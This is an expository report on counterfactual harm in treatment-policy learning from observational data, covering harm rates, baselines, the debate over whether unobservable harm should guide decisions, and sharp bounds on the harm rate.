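# Penalising harm when learning policies from logged data

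## Why a policy that is best on average can harm many people

Policy learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that uses records of past decisions to work out which action suits which person. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each person based on their recorded features. For example, a policy might give a drug to one kind of patient but not another, offer a training course to some jobseekers, or show a new version of a web page to some visitors. Economists call the problem treatment choice, and medical statisticians call the rules individualised treatment rules. When decisions are made in sequence and each action affects later situations, the problem is usually called reinforcement learning.

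Methods in all these fields mostly look for the policy with the highest average outcome. But the average can rise even when a large minority end up worse off than if nobody had intervened. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give an example in which an intervention benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average goes up, so a decision-maker who cares only about the average treats everyone, including the 40% who are harmed.

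### Learning from logged data

Logged data are records of individuals, the actions taken and the outcomes that followed. An earlier rule or habit, called the logging policy, chose those actions, and no new experiment is possible. The logging policy might be a coin toss, as in a randomised trial, or the judgement of the doctors on duty, as in a hospital archive.

One such archive has become a standard test case. According to *High Resolution Treatment Effects Estimation*, researchers followed 5,735 critically ill adults at five US medical centres between 1989 and 1994. Doctors gave 2,184 of them a right heart catheter, a monitoring device, within 24 hours of admission, and treated the other 3,551 without one. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) uses survival beyond 30 days as the outcome; 3,817 patients survived that long and 1,918 did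 not. The data also include 50 features of each patient, such as diagnosis, vital signs, other illnesses, age and income.

Each patient has two potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for what would happen with the catheter and Y(0) for what would happen without it, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. Only the potential outcome for the action taken ever comes to light, which means that nobody can compute Y(1) − Y(0), the effect on the individual, for a single person in the file. Averages are easier. The average effect among patients who share the features x is

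τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so an analyst can estimate each mean from a different group of people. Among patients with features x, the estimated difference is the survival rate of those who were catheterised minus the survival rate of those who were not.

That subtraction gives the effect of the catheter only if two conditions hold. The first is that the records contain every common cause of the action and the outcome, an assumption called no unmeasured confounding. Doctors gave the catheter to sicker people, who die more often with or without it. *So Many Choices* (Keele and Grieve, 2025) reports that, before treatment, the catheterised patients had a mean score of 61 on a standard scale of acute illness, against 51 for the rest, and a mean blood pressure of 68, against 85. Sepsis with multiple organ failure was present in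 32% of them, against 15% of the rest. Comparing patients with the same recorded features corrects for such differences, provided that those features include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances of survival. If doctors also reacted to something unrecorded that affected survival, the estimated effect of the catheter will include the effect of that factor.

No calculation on the records can confirm that the list is complete. A randomised trial meets the condition by design, but Jin and Egami say that analysts using an archive have to judge from knowledge of the field whether it holds. *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome* reports that the original investigators of the catheter data had a panel of four intensive-care specialists and three cardiologists choose the features for adjustment. Even after that adjustment, the investigators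 found higher 30-day mortality among the catheterised patients. *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* reports that two US health bodies, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), issued a consensus statement in favour of randomised trials of the catheter.

The second condition is overlap, which means that the logging policy must have sometimes taken each action for every kind of individual. The probability of treatment given x must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. If doctors had catheterised every patient with septic organ failure, the data would contain no untreated patients of that kind, and any estimate of how they fare without a catheter would be an extrapolation from people unlike them. Wu and colleagues require slightly more. They assume that the probability stays a fixed distance from both 0 and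 1, because having only a handful of untreated patients is little better than having none.

### What the average effect leaves out

Treating people with features x changes their average outcome by τ(x), so the policy that is best on average treats every group for which τ(x) is above zero. Because the decision depends only on the sign of τ(x), two groups with the same average effect get the same decision, no matter how the effects on individuals vary within each group.

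Wu and colleagues show that a drug can have the same average effect in two groups but harm many more people in one of them. In the first group, the drug helps 80% of people and harms the other 20%, who would have done better without it, while in the second it helps 60% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the outcome is either good or bad, each person helped counts as +1 and each person harmed as −1, so the average effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first group and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in the second.

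Three further quantities show the difference. Each compares an action a with a reference action a′, such as no treatment, which is the baseline for measuring harm.

- The harm rate is the share of individuals whose outcome under a is worse than it would have been under a′: HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x).
- The benefit rate is the share whose outcome is better: Pr(Y(a) > Y(a′) | X = x).
- The harm value is the expected size of the loss, with everyone who escapes harm counted as zero: HQ(x; a, a′) = E[max(Y(a′) − Y(a), 0) | X = x].

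For a binary outcome, the individual effect can only be +1, 0 or −1, so the average effect is the share of people who benefit (the benefit rate) minus the share who are harmed (the harm rate). The average can therefore be positive even when the harm rate is large, as long as the benefit rate is larger. A policy that follows the sign of τ(x) depends only on the difference between the two rates.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines a harm value alongside the harm rate. The harm value matters when outcomes come in degrees, because it takes into account how much each person loses. If a treatment lowers the scores of 20 people in a hundred by one point each on some health scale, the harm rate and the harm value are both 0.2. If it lowers the same people's scores by ten points each, the harm rate stays at 0.2 but the harm value rises to 2. With a binary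 outcome, every loss has size one, so the two are equal. The earlier identity also has a version for graded outcomes, in which the average effect equals the expected gain, counting those who do not gain as zero, minus the harm value.

Li and colleagues point out that a treatment with a positive average effect can still harm many people when individual effects vary widely. If these effects follow a bell curve with a mean gain of 1, the treatment harms about 16% of people when the standard deviation is 1 and about 40% when it is 4.

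Two treatments with the same survival rate can also differ in how many patients they harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so total survival is 80%. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Recovery rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments. But half of the patients killed by the allergic reaction would have survived untreated, so the second treatment has a harm rate of 10%, compared with zero for the first.

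Nor does an average effect of zero mean that nothing happened. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, takes the case in which each potential outcome is an independent fair coin toss. The average effect is nil, and a quarter of the population goes from a good outcome to a bad one. (His name for the harm rate is the "fraction negatively affected", and part of the later literature uses it too.)

| Example | Benefit rate | Harm rate | Unchanged | Average effect |
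|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, first group | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, second group | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Richens and colleagues, first treatment | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Richens and colleagues, second treatment | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Jin and Egami | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Kallus | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |

These populations are invented, so we know both potential outcomes for each person. Real records contain only one, so estimating a harm rate requires further assumptions, and real examples are hard to establish. Wu and colleagues give the example of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial of 1,690 patients, it cut 28-day mortality to about 6 percentage points below the control group's 31%, and the FDA approved it in 2001. A separate analysis then linked it to a 1.5% increase in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011. This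 example is weaker than it looks, because bleeding is a different outcome from survival, and the FDA notice that Wu and colleagues cite says the drug was withdrawn for failing to show a survival benefit, which put the average effect itself in doubt.

The harm rate of a whole policy is the average of the harm rates of the groups it treats, with everyone who gets the reference action counted as zero. Because this average is taken over the entire population, it can be small even when the policy harms a large share of the people it treats. A policy that treats one person in ten and harms half of them has a harm rate of 5%. If it decides for 10,000 newcomers, it will harm 500 of them on average.

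### Decisions that follow one another

A doctor treating a chronic illness makes a new decision at every visit, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. Li and colleagues model this with the standard reinforcement learning framework. At step t, the individual is in a state X_t, made up of the features recorded at that moment. The policy picks an action A_t, an outcome Y_t follows, and the individual moves to the next state X_{t+1} with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

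The aim is now a high cumulative outcome,

Y_0 + γY_1 + γ²Y_2 + …,

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later outcomes count. At γ = 0 only the immediate outcome matters. At γ = 0.9, the value in Li and colleagues' own experiments, an outcome ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of the same outcome today. An action with a poor immediate result can still be the right one if it leads to a better next state.

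Both conditions on the records still apply, but the first is stricter. The state must now include every common cause of the action and the outcome, and every common cause of the action and the next state. Li and colleagues assess harm at each step t by comparing the outcome under the chosen action with the outcome at that same step under the reference action.

In the motivating example, four patients go through two steps, with a choice between surgery and medication at each step. Medication is the reference action. All four patients are in state 1 at the first step and state 2 at the second. A policy depends only on the state, so it has to treat all four alike at each step, even though surgery suits some of them and not others.

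At the first step, surgery gives the higher total, 18 over the four patients. At the second, surgery gives 12 and medication 11. The policy that is best on average therefore operates on everyone twice, for a total of 18 + 12 = 30. Its average harm rate is 1/2, because four of the eight operations leave the patient with a worse outcome than medication would have. A policy that uses surgery at the first step and medication at the second has a total of 18 + 11 = 29 and an average harm rate of 1/4. The first operation still harms two patients, but nobody can be harmed at the second step because everyone gets medication, the reference action.

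In these figures, surgery at the second step harms two of the four patients, and the other two together gain only one unit more than those two lose. A policy that maximises the total therefore chooses surgery. The numbers are synthetic, and avoiding this harm lowers the total by only one unit. If it lowered the total by ten, the choice would be much harder. Even the safer policy leaves two patients worse off at the first step, because the recorded state does not distinguish them from the other two.

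As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose estimating, for each recorded state and action, the risk that the action left the individual worse off than the reference action would have. They then subtract a multiple of that estimate from the recorded outcome and use an ordinary learning algorithm to learn a policy from the adjusted outcomes.

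## Choosing what counts as harm, and compared with what

An analyst has to define harm before subtracting a penalty for it from the outcome. A treatment might leave a patient worse off than they would have been without it. It might cause a separate bad event, such as a haemorrhage, which doctors record alongside the main outcome. Or it might lower a group's average outcome below what current practice achieves. These definitions require different data, and the same treatment can be harmful under one but beneficial under another. Each definition also needs a baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion.

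### Worse off than the same person would have been

Richens and colleagues start from a standard account of harm in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if, on balance, that person would have been better off without it. To turn this into a measurement, they use a utility function U, which scores how good a result is for the person. If action a has led to outcome y for someone with features x, the harm is

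h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(a′, x, Y(a′)) − U(a, x, y)) | a, x, y],

where a′ is the reference action. The analyst takes what actually happened to the person, works out how they might have fared under the reference action, and averages the shortfalls, entering zero wherever they would have done no better. If the outcome itself serves as the utility, averaging h over everything that a might lead to gives the harm value.

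Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has put $80 into the stock market, and her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return scales it by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the extra $10 doesn't reduce the variance. Once the penalty exceeds a small value, it shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, either makes the trade or scales the investment up, and never lowers Alice's expected return.

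Richens and colleagues also argue that an objective without counterfactuals cannot reliably avoid harm. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least the same expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective that penalises harm, however slightly, never selects such an action, because the alternative always scores higher. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the features, the action and the actual outcome, some change in how outcomes arise will make it select a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains after the change.

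The two treatments from the previous section show how this can happen. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but one harms nobody and the other kills a fifth of patients through an allergic reaction. A designer who knows this could penalise deaths after the allergenic treatment. Suppose the treatments then swap mechanisms, so that the formerly harmless one causes the reaction. Survival is still 80% under both, so retraining changes nothing, and the penalty now steers patients towards the treatment that harms them.

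But an analyst with a harm penalty would make the same mistake unless they found out about the swap, which they could not do from the survival records. The theorem compares objectives that anyone can compute from data to an objective that requires the full causal model, which Richens and colleagues assume is known in their main results. It also proves only that a damaging change exists, not how likely one is.

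Their experiment concerns the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They took a model fitted to data from randomised trials, in which a daily dose of a milligrams reduces the severity of symptoms by

Y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here f is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary at random, and ε is noise. The reference action is a dose of zero. With no penalty, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With a penalty of 100 units of outcome per unit of harm value, it falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to halve the expected harm reduces the average improvement by 0.2%, and lowering it enough to cut the harm by 90% reduces the average improvement by 2%. Near the top of the curve, the average hardly changes with the dose, while the harm is still rising steeply.

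These percentages are relative to the harm at the best average dose, which seems small, since it takes a weight of 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The results also depend on an assumption that no trial can check. The model gives each patient the same noise, ε, at every dose, so it cancels when the analyst compares a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. If the noise differed between doses, the harm would also be different.

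Richens and colleagues then altered the model so that outcomes varied widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses. Penalising variance had favoured lower doses with less harm in the original model, but it now led to a dose with less benefit and more harm than maximising the average outcome would have.

### A separately recorded adverse event

The harm that worries people is often something doctors can see, such as serious bleeding with Xigris, the sepsis drug described earlier. Hospitals can record bleeding in both treated and untreated patients, so an analyst can estimate the increase by comparing the two rates. This needs no assumption about what would have happened to any individual, although archive data must still meet the conditions on confounding and overlap. By contrast, the Xigris trial could not show how many patients died who would have lived without the drug. Its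 mortality figures are compatible with any share from zero to about 25% of treated patients, the total share who died.

Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, build a learning method around such events. Their policy gives each person a probability of treatment π(x). It should make the average outcome as high as possible subject to

E[π(X)Δν(X)] ≤ α,

where Δν(x) is the amount by which treatment raises the probability of the adverse event among people with features x, and α is the largest increase that the decision-maker will accept across the population. Suppose that Xigris raises the risk of serious bleeding by 1.5 percentage points in every patient. A limit of 2 points then allows a policy to treat everyone. A limit of 1 point allows it to treat two-thirds of patients, who should be the ones with the most to gain in survival.

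The method divides the records into three parts:

- The analyst uses the first part to estimate how the outcome and the adverse event depend on features and treatment.
- On the second, an algorithm searches for a score that stays close to the average effect of treatment while keeping the added adverse events down, and converts the score into a probability of treatment. It repeats the search with different weights on the adverse events, correcting its estimates for bias as it goes.
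- The third part decides between the resulting candidates. A candidate passes if the upper 95% confidence bound on its added adverse events is within the limit, and the winner is the one with the highest lower bound on the average outcome. If none passes, the recommendation is to treat nobody.

The confidence levels do not account for how many candidates the analyst tries, so the chance that one passes by luck may be higher than the 95% level implies.

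Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten features, a limit of 0.1 and samples of 3,000, 6,000 and 18,000 people, with 50 repetitions at each size. They then measured the true outcomes and adverse events on a million simulated people whose potential outcomes they knew. As the samples grew, the learned policies clustered around the one the method produces when the true distributions are known. An older method for randomised trials, BR-O, failed to converge in 33 of 50 runs in the main scenario and sometimes achieved a higher average outcome by exceeding the limit. But BR-O did better than the new method in one of the other scenarios. All the tests used simulated treatment effects, though one started from real features and outcomes.

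The method assumes that treatment raises the risk of the adverse event for every kind of person. If treatment also never prevents the event in anyone, the increase in risk equals the harm rate for that event. Otherwise, the increase equals the harm rate minus the rate at which treatment prevents the event. For example, if a drug causes a bleed in five patients out of a hundred and prevents a bleed in three others, the risk rises by two percentage points.

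This definition has the strongest evidence behind it when people can name the harm in advance and record it. It doesn't cover harm within the main outcome, such as a death that would not have happened without treatment. It also counts a bleed against the policy even if the drug saved that patient's life. A limit on bleeding would have missed Xigris's failure to show a survival benefit.

### A group average worse than the status quo

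Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if, among people with the same relevant features, expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it:

E[U(Y(1)) | X = x] < E[U(Y(0)) | X = x].

Their argument for it comes from medical ethics. When trials find that a new treatment is no worse than the standard one, a doctor who prescribes the new one has taken due care, even though some patients would have done better on the standard one. If doing no harm means taking due care, it cannot require that no patient ever loses out.

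Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and co-authors apply a similar standard to entire policies in their work on safe policy learning. Their baseline is the rule already in force, such as one that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. They look for a better rule while limiting the chance that its average outcome is worse than the existing rule's.

This definition requires only averages, so it is much easier to apply than counterfactual harm. But it cannot address the problem that this report began with, because a drug that helps 80% of a group and harms 20% does no interventionist harm. More generally, a policy that treats only groups with a positive average effect never does interventionist harm, so penalising such harm would not change the policy that is best on average. The penalty protects people from a policy learned from misleading estimates, but not the minority who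 are harmed even when the estimates are correct.

Better records bring the two definitions closer together. The more an analyst knows about each patient, the more alike the people in each group are. If the analyst could predict every outcome perfectly from the records, the average effect in a group would equal the effect on each person in it.

### How many lose, or how much

Anyone who chooses counterfactual harm must also choose between the harm rate and the harm value. Suppose one treatment lowers the health scores of 30 people in 100 by one point each, and another lowers the scores of five in 100 by 20 points each. The first has a harm rate of 0.30 and a harm value of 0.3. The second has a harm rate of 0.05 and a harm value of 1.0. Penalising the harm rate therefore favours the second treatment, while penalising the harm value favours the first.

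The harm value looks like the better measure here, because 20 points is a serious loss and one point may be trivial. But it assumes that 20 people losing one point each is as bad as one person losing 20. The harm rate requires only that people agree on which outcomes are better. When outcomes are ordered categories, such as death, chronic illness and cure, someone has to assign numbers to them before the harm value can be calculated.

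### The choice of baseline

The reference action can be the same for everyone, such as a placebo, or it can vary from person to person according to a reference policy. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing with a placebo to judge whether a medicine harms, and with standard clinical practice to judge whether a doctor was negligent. If the reference for the heart catheter is "no catheter", only inserting one can do harm. If the reference is what doctors did at the time, withholding a catheter from a patient who would have received one can also do harm, but inserting one in that patient cannot.

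An action can only harm people who would have done better under the reference action, so a poor reference action makes almost any alternative look harmless. Suppose an obsolete drug cures 10% of patients, the current standard cures 70% and a new drug cures 60%. The new drug's harm rate is at most 10% compared with the obsolete drug, but between 10% and 40% compared with the current standard. If the reference action cured nobody, every alternative would have a harm rate of zero, however few patients it cured.

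With three or more options, the choice of baseline can determine which alternative does less harm. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, ranked from death to a cure without side effects. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, the second-worst outcome. With weak antibiotics, a sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form, the third-worst outcome. The harm rates can only be given as ranges because the results do not show which outcome each patient would have had under another treatment.

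| Reference action | Harm rate of no treatment | Harm rate of strong antibiotics | Harm rate of weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 |

A doctor who compares the treatments in pairs by harm rate gets a circular ranking. Strong antibiotics are at least as good as nothing, weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones, and nothing is better than weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud say this happens because the harm rate leaves out the size of each loss. They recommend comparing expected utilities, which cannot produce a circular ranking, but they show that the resulting order depends entirely on the numbers assigned to the outcomes. One reasonable-looking scale puts strong antibiotics first, and another puts no treatment first.

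Keeping the same reference action throughout also breaks the circle, because each treatment then has a single harm rate. A learner that subtracts a penalty measured against one fixed baseline will therefore rank its options consistently, but the ranking still depends on the baseline, as the table shows. When the baseline is no treatment, strong antibiotics do less harm than weak ones. When it is strong antibiotics, weak ones do no more harm than leaving the patient untreated. When it is weak antibiotics, leaving the patient untreated does less harm than strong ones.

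### Why the baseline has an advantage

For a binary outcome, the average effect is the benefit rate B minus the harm rate H. Let the penalty weight β be the amount of outcome that the analyst subtracts per unit of harm rate. The penalised advantage of an action over the reference action is then

B − H − βH = B − (1 + β)H.

The reference action scores zero because people already get it, so it cannot make anyone worse off. An alternative scores higher only if its average effect exceeds the harm penalty, which means that the share it helps, B, must be more than (1 + β) times the share it harms, H. The break-even penalty weight is the average effect divided by the harm rate. It is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 in the group where a drug helps 80% and harms 20%, but only 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 where an intervention helps 60% and harms 40%. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses the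 same ratio, with the largest possible harm rate in place of the unknown true one, to find the strongest aversion to harm under which treatment is still justified.

If the analyst gave benefits the same extra weight as harms, the score would be (1 + β)(B − H), which is the average effect multiplied by a constant, so the policy would not change. A harm penalty can therefore change the policy only by weighting harms and benefits unequally.

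In Kallus's example of independent coin tosses, the two actions are equally good, and switching from either one to the other harms as many people as it helps. Any penalty weight above zero then favours whichever action the analyst has named as the baseline.

Sarvet and Stensrud question whether such an advantage is fair. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it. Anyone who weighs the first more heavily has to regard giving the drug as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing. This is reasonable when the drug is experimental and the alternative is well-tested care, but less so when "no treatment" means leaving someone with a deadly disease.

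### Should harm that nobody can observe guide decisions?

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued in 2023 that a doctor should look at the probabilities of benefit and harm as well as the average effect. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They set out an example of Mueller and Pearl's in which men and women have the same trial results but different harm rates. In the trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, the results are as follows:

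| Per 100 people choosing for themselves | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 70 | 70 |
| Take it and recover | 49 | 19 |
| Decline it | 30 | 30 |
| Decline it and recover | 21 | 21 |

Of every 100 men, 21 recover without the drug, and all 21 are men who would decline it. So none of the 70 who would choose the drug recover without it. If every man takes it, 49 recover, and all 49 are men who would choose it, so none of the other 30 recover on it. The drug therefore helps 49 of every 100 men and harms 21. By the same reasoning, it helps 28 of every 100 women and harms none.

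Mueller and Pearl would treat the women and weigh harm against benefit for the men. A doctor who insists on three times as much benefit as harm, equivalent to a penalty weight of 2, would not treat a man whose own preference is unknown, because the benefit (49%) is less than three times the harm (21%). Dawid and Senn object that applying this rule to every such man lowers the recovery rate from 49% to 21%. They add that the simplest solution is to ask each man what he would choose. The doctor can see without counterfactuals that giving the drug only to men who want it raises the recovery rate to 70%.

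They also doubt that the example could occur in practice, because the calculation works only if the people inside and outside the trial are alike. They point out that even two sub-studies of one large arthritis trial recruited noticeably different patients, despite almost identical protocols.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove a formal version of the last part of this argument. If an analyst can combine trial data with data on what people choose for themselves, the combined data prove that a treatment harms someone exactly when they prove that it lowers the average outcome either among those who would choose it or among those who would decline it. An analyst using counterfactual reasoning therefore never detects a harm that would be missed by comparing these averages. The theorem covers only whether the data prove that some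 harm exists. A penalty needs an estimate of how much harm there is, even when the data are compatible with none, so the two approaches can still recommend different treatments.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out that when the outcome is death, policies that weigh counterfactual harm will, in general, let more people die. This is because moving away from the policy with the best average outcome can only lower the average. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) treats the disagreement as one about the size of the penalty, since Dawid and Senn's rule is the same as Mueller and Pearl's with a weight of zero. On that view, the penalty is meant to accept a lower average, and its weight needs to be justified.

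Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give one example against penalising harm and one in favour. In the first, which comes from the critics Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, someone forced to play Russian roulette can choose a one-in-six or a one-in-seven chance of death. If the chances are independent, and being saved by the safer option earns only half as much credit as being saved by the other, the rule picks the more dangerous option. Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who puts more weight on harm caused by the state might reasonably prefer release, although bail leads to fewer new arrests on average.

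They also reply to the charge that such preferences are incoherent. They prove that a decision-maker who maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice if each option is described by all its potential outcomes, not only the one that occurs. Two treatments with the same survival rate are then different options if they save different people. The proof shows that someone can hold these preferences consistently, but not that a hospital should adopt them or that anyone can measure all the potential outcomes they depend on.

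The measurement problem is harder to answer. The two treatments in the earlier example both have 80% survival, but any harm penalty favours the harmless one. Swapping their labels would leave every survival record the same but reverse the ranking. Sarvet and Stensrud object that a patient can almost never learn whether the treatment harmed them, and that nobody can check a policy that penalises harm by direct observation. Dawid and Senn go further and doubt that a person has a definite outcome under a treatment they never receive. According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), this part of the dispute depends on whether adding unobserved variables can always make a probabilistic causal model deterministic, as Pearl holds and Dawid denies.

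One reply is that people already care about such differences. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the harmless treatment because a death caused by a doctor is ethically different from a death caused by a disease. Under American malpractice law, liability also depends on whether an injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's action. But Sarvet and Stensrud respond that liability requires near-certainty, not just a high probability, that the patient would survive without the treatment and die with it. In those cases, ordinary outcome rates give the same answer.

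The doctors in the example also know that one treatment causes an allergic reaction, which the survival records leave out. If hospitals record these reactions, an analyst can limit them directly as an adverse event. If a test can predict them, doctors can avoid giving the treatment to patients who would react. In either case, the extra information supports the ranking without any claim about unobservable outcomes.

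Koch and colleagues identify the largest class of counterfactual utilities whose expected value the data can determine. For a binary outcome, this class excludes any utility that penalises harm more than it rewards benefit, so restricting the utility function to this class rules out every harm penalty.

An analyst can stop claiming to know which of the two treatments does the harm. The largest harm rate compatible with the survival records is 20% for both, since only the 20% who die can have been harmed. A penalty based on that worst case gives both treatments the same score, as does one that assumes the same correlation between treated and untreated outcomes for both. The ranking then no longer depends on something untestable, but the treatment that harms nobody receives the same penalty as the one that kills.

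## Estimating the harm rate from logged data

To subtract a harm penalty, an analyst must estimate the harm rate, which depends on how each person's two potential outcomes pair up. No record contains both outcomes, but the success rates under each action confine the harm rate to a range. Choosing a single figure within that range requires an assumption about the pairing.

### Why even a perfect trial leaves the harm rate open

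Suppose a huge, flawless randomised trial finds that 50% of people succeed under the reference action and 70% succeed with the treatment. Two very different populations would produce this result:

| Per 100 people | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 50 | 20 |
| Succeed only with treatment (helped) | 20 | 50 |
| Succeed only without treatment (harmed) | 0 | 30 |
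| Fail either way | 30 | 0 |

The treatment harms nobody in the first population and 30 in every hundred people in the second. Recruiting more people would only confirm the same two percentages. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that randomisation doesn't help either, because it gives no information about how a person's outcome with the treatment pairs with their outcome without it.

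Kallus showed that unlimited data would determine the harm rate exactly only if, for almost every kind of person the policy treats, either the outcome with treatment or the outcome without it is certain. If everyone of a certain kind would fail without treatment, treatment can't harm any of them. If everyone would succeed without it, every failure under treatment is a harm, and the analyst can count the failures. When neither outcome is certain, even unlimited data give only a range for the harm rate.

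### The range that the records allow

Let μ0 and μ1 be the success rates under the reference action and the treatment among people with the same features, and let H be their harm rate. A harmed person succeeds without treatment and fails with it. The harmed are therefore part of the share μ0 who succeed without treatment, and also part of the share 1 − μ1 who fail with it, so H cannot exceed either. For the lower limit, consider the people who succeed without treatment and are not harmed by it. Their share is μ0 − H, and since they all succeed with treatment too, it cannot exceed μ1. Together these limits give

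max(0, μ0 − μ1) ≤ H ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the harm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and the two populations in the table are at the ends of this range. Narrowing the range requires more information, because every value in between is also the harm rate of a possible population. In a population with harm rate H, a share μ0 − H succeeds either way, μ1 − μ0 + H succeeds only with treatment, and 1 − μ1 − H fails either way. None of these shares is negative as long as H stays within the limits. Statisticians call such limits sharp. Jin and Egami credit the version without features to Gadbury and colleagues in 2004, and the version with features to Zhang and colleagues in 2013.

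The harm rate lies at either end of the range only in extreme populations. Wu, Ding and colleagues show that it reaches the upper limit only if the population contains nobody who would succeed under both options or nobody who would fail under both. If some patients with a disease would die and others would survive whatever the doctors did, the true harm rate must be below the upper limit.

Features can narrow the range from both sides. Suppose that the treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 80% in one half of the population and lowers it from 90% to 60% in the other half. The overall rates are still 50% and 70%, but the harm rate is between 0 and 0.1 in the first half and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, so the overall harm rate is between 0.15 and 0.25. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) studies limits obtained by sorting people into groups by their features.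 These limits equal the 2004 limits when there is a single group and approach the sharp limits with features as the groups get finer.

The range narrows more when the features predict the outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus, it shrank from 0–0.5 to a single point at 0.25 as the features became more predictive. He also used data from a French experiment on help for unemployed people, where the outcome was finding a new job within six months. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling would have slightly raised the average rate of re-employment. Without features, the records were compatible with no harm. The features predicted re-employment rather poorly, but using them raised the lower limit and its confidence bound above zero. Some people must therefore do worse under public counselling, although the records cannot identify them individually.

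Logged data cannot prove that a policy harms anyone if it treats only groups with a positive average effect. In every such group μ0 is below μ1, so the lower limit on the harm rate is zero. The data can show that treating everyone would harm some people, but for the policy with the best average outcome they can only give an upper limit on the harm.

To estimate the ceiling, an analyst has to decide for each kind of person whether μ0 or 1 − μ1 is smaller. Picking the wrong one gives a ceiling that is too high but still valid. Kallus's method uses this fact:

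- It splits the records into parts and fits its models on all but one part at a time.
- It applies the models to the part left out, corrects the result with the observed outcomes and the probability of treatment, and averages over all the records.

In a randomised trial, where the analyst knows the probability of treatment, errors in the outcome models can make the estimated range too wide but do not invalidate it in large samples.

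### Assumptions that narrow the range for binary outcomes

The simplest assumption is that the two potential outcomes are independent among people with the same features. Knowing how someone would fare without treatment would then give no clue to how they would fare with it. The harm rate is the chance of success without treatment multiplied by the chance of failure with it:

H = μ0(1 − μ1) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

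A weaker approach is to assume a range for the outcome correlation, ρ. For two binary outcomes, the covariance is the share who succeed either way minus μ0μ1. Since the share who succeed either way is μ0 − H, the covariance equals μ0(1 − μ1) − H. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives ρ, and rearranging gives

H = μ0(1 − μ1) − ρ√[μ0(1 − μ0)μ1(1 − μ1)].

In the example, the harm rate is H = 0.15 − 0.229ρ, so it is at most about 0.127 if ρ is at least 0.1. Because the success rates differ, the correlation ρ must lie between about −0.65 and 0.65 rather than between −1 and 1. At these two values, H reaches its limits of 0.3 and 0.

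| Assumption, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.30 |
| Outcome correlation of zero or more | 0 to 0.15 |
| Outcome correlation of at least 0.1 | 0 to 0.127 |
| Outcome correlation between 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.058 to 0.127 |
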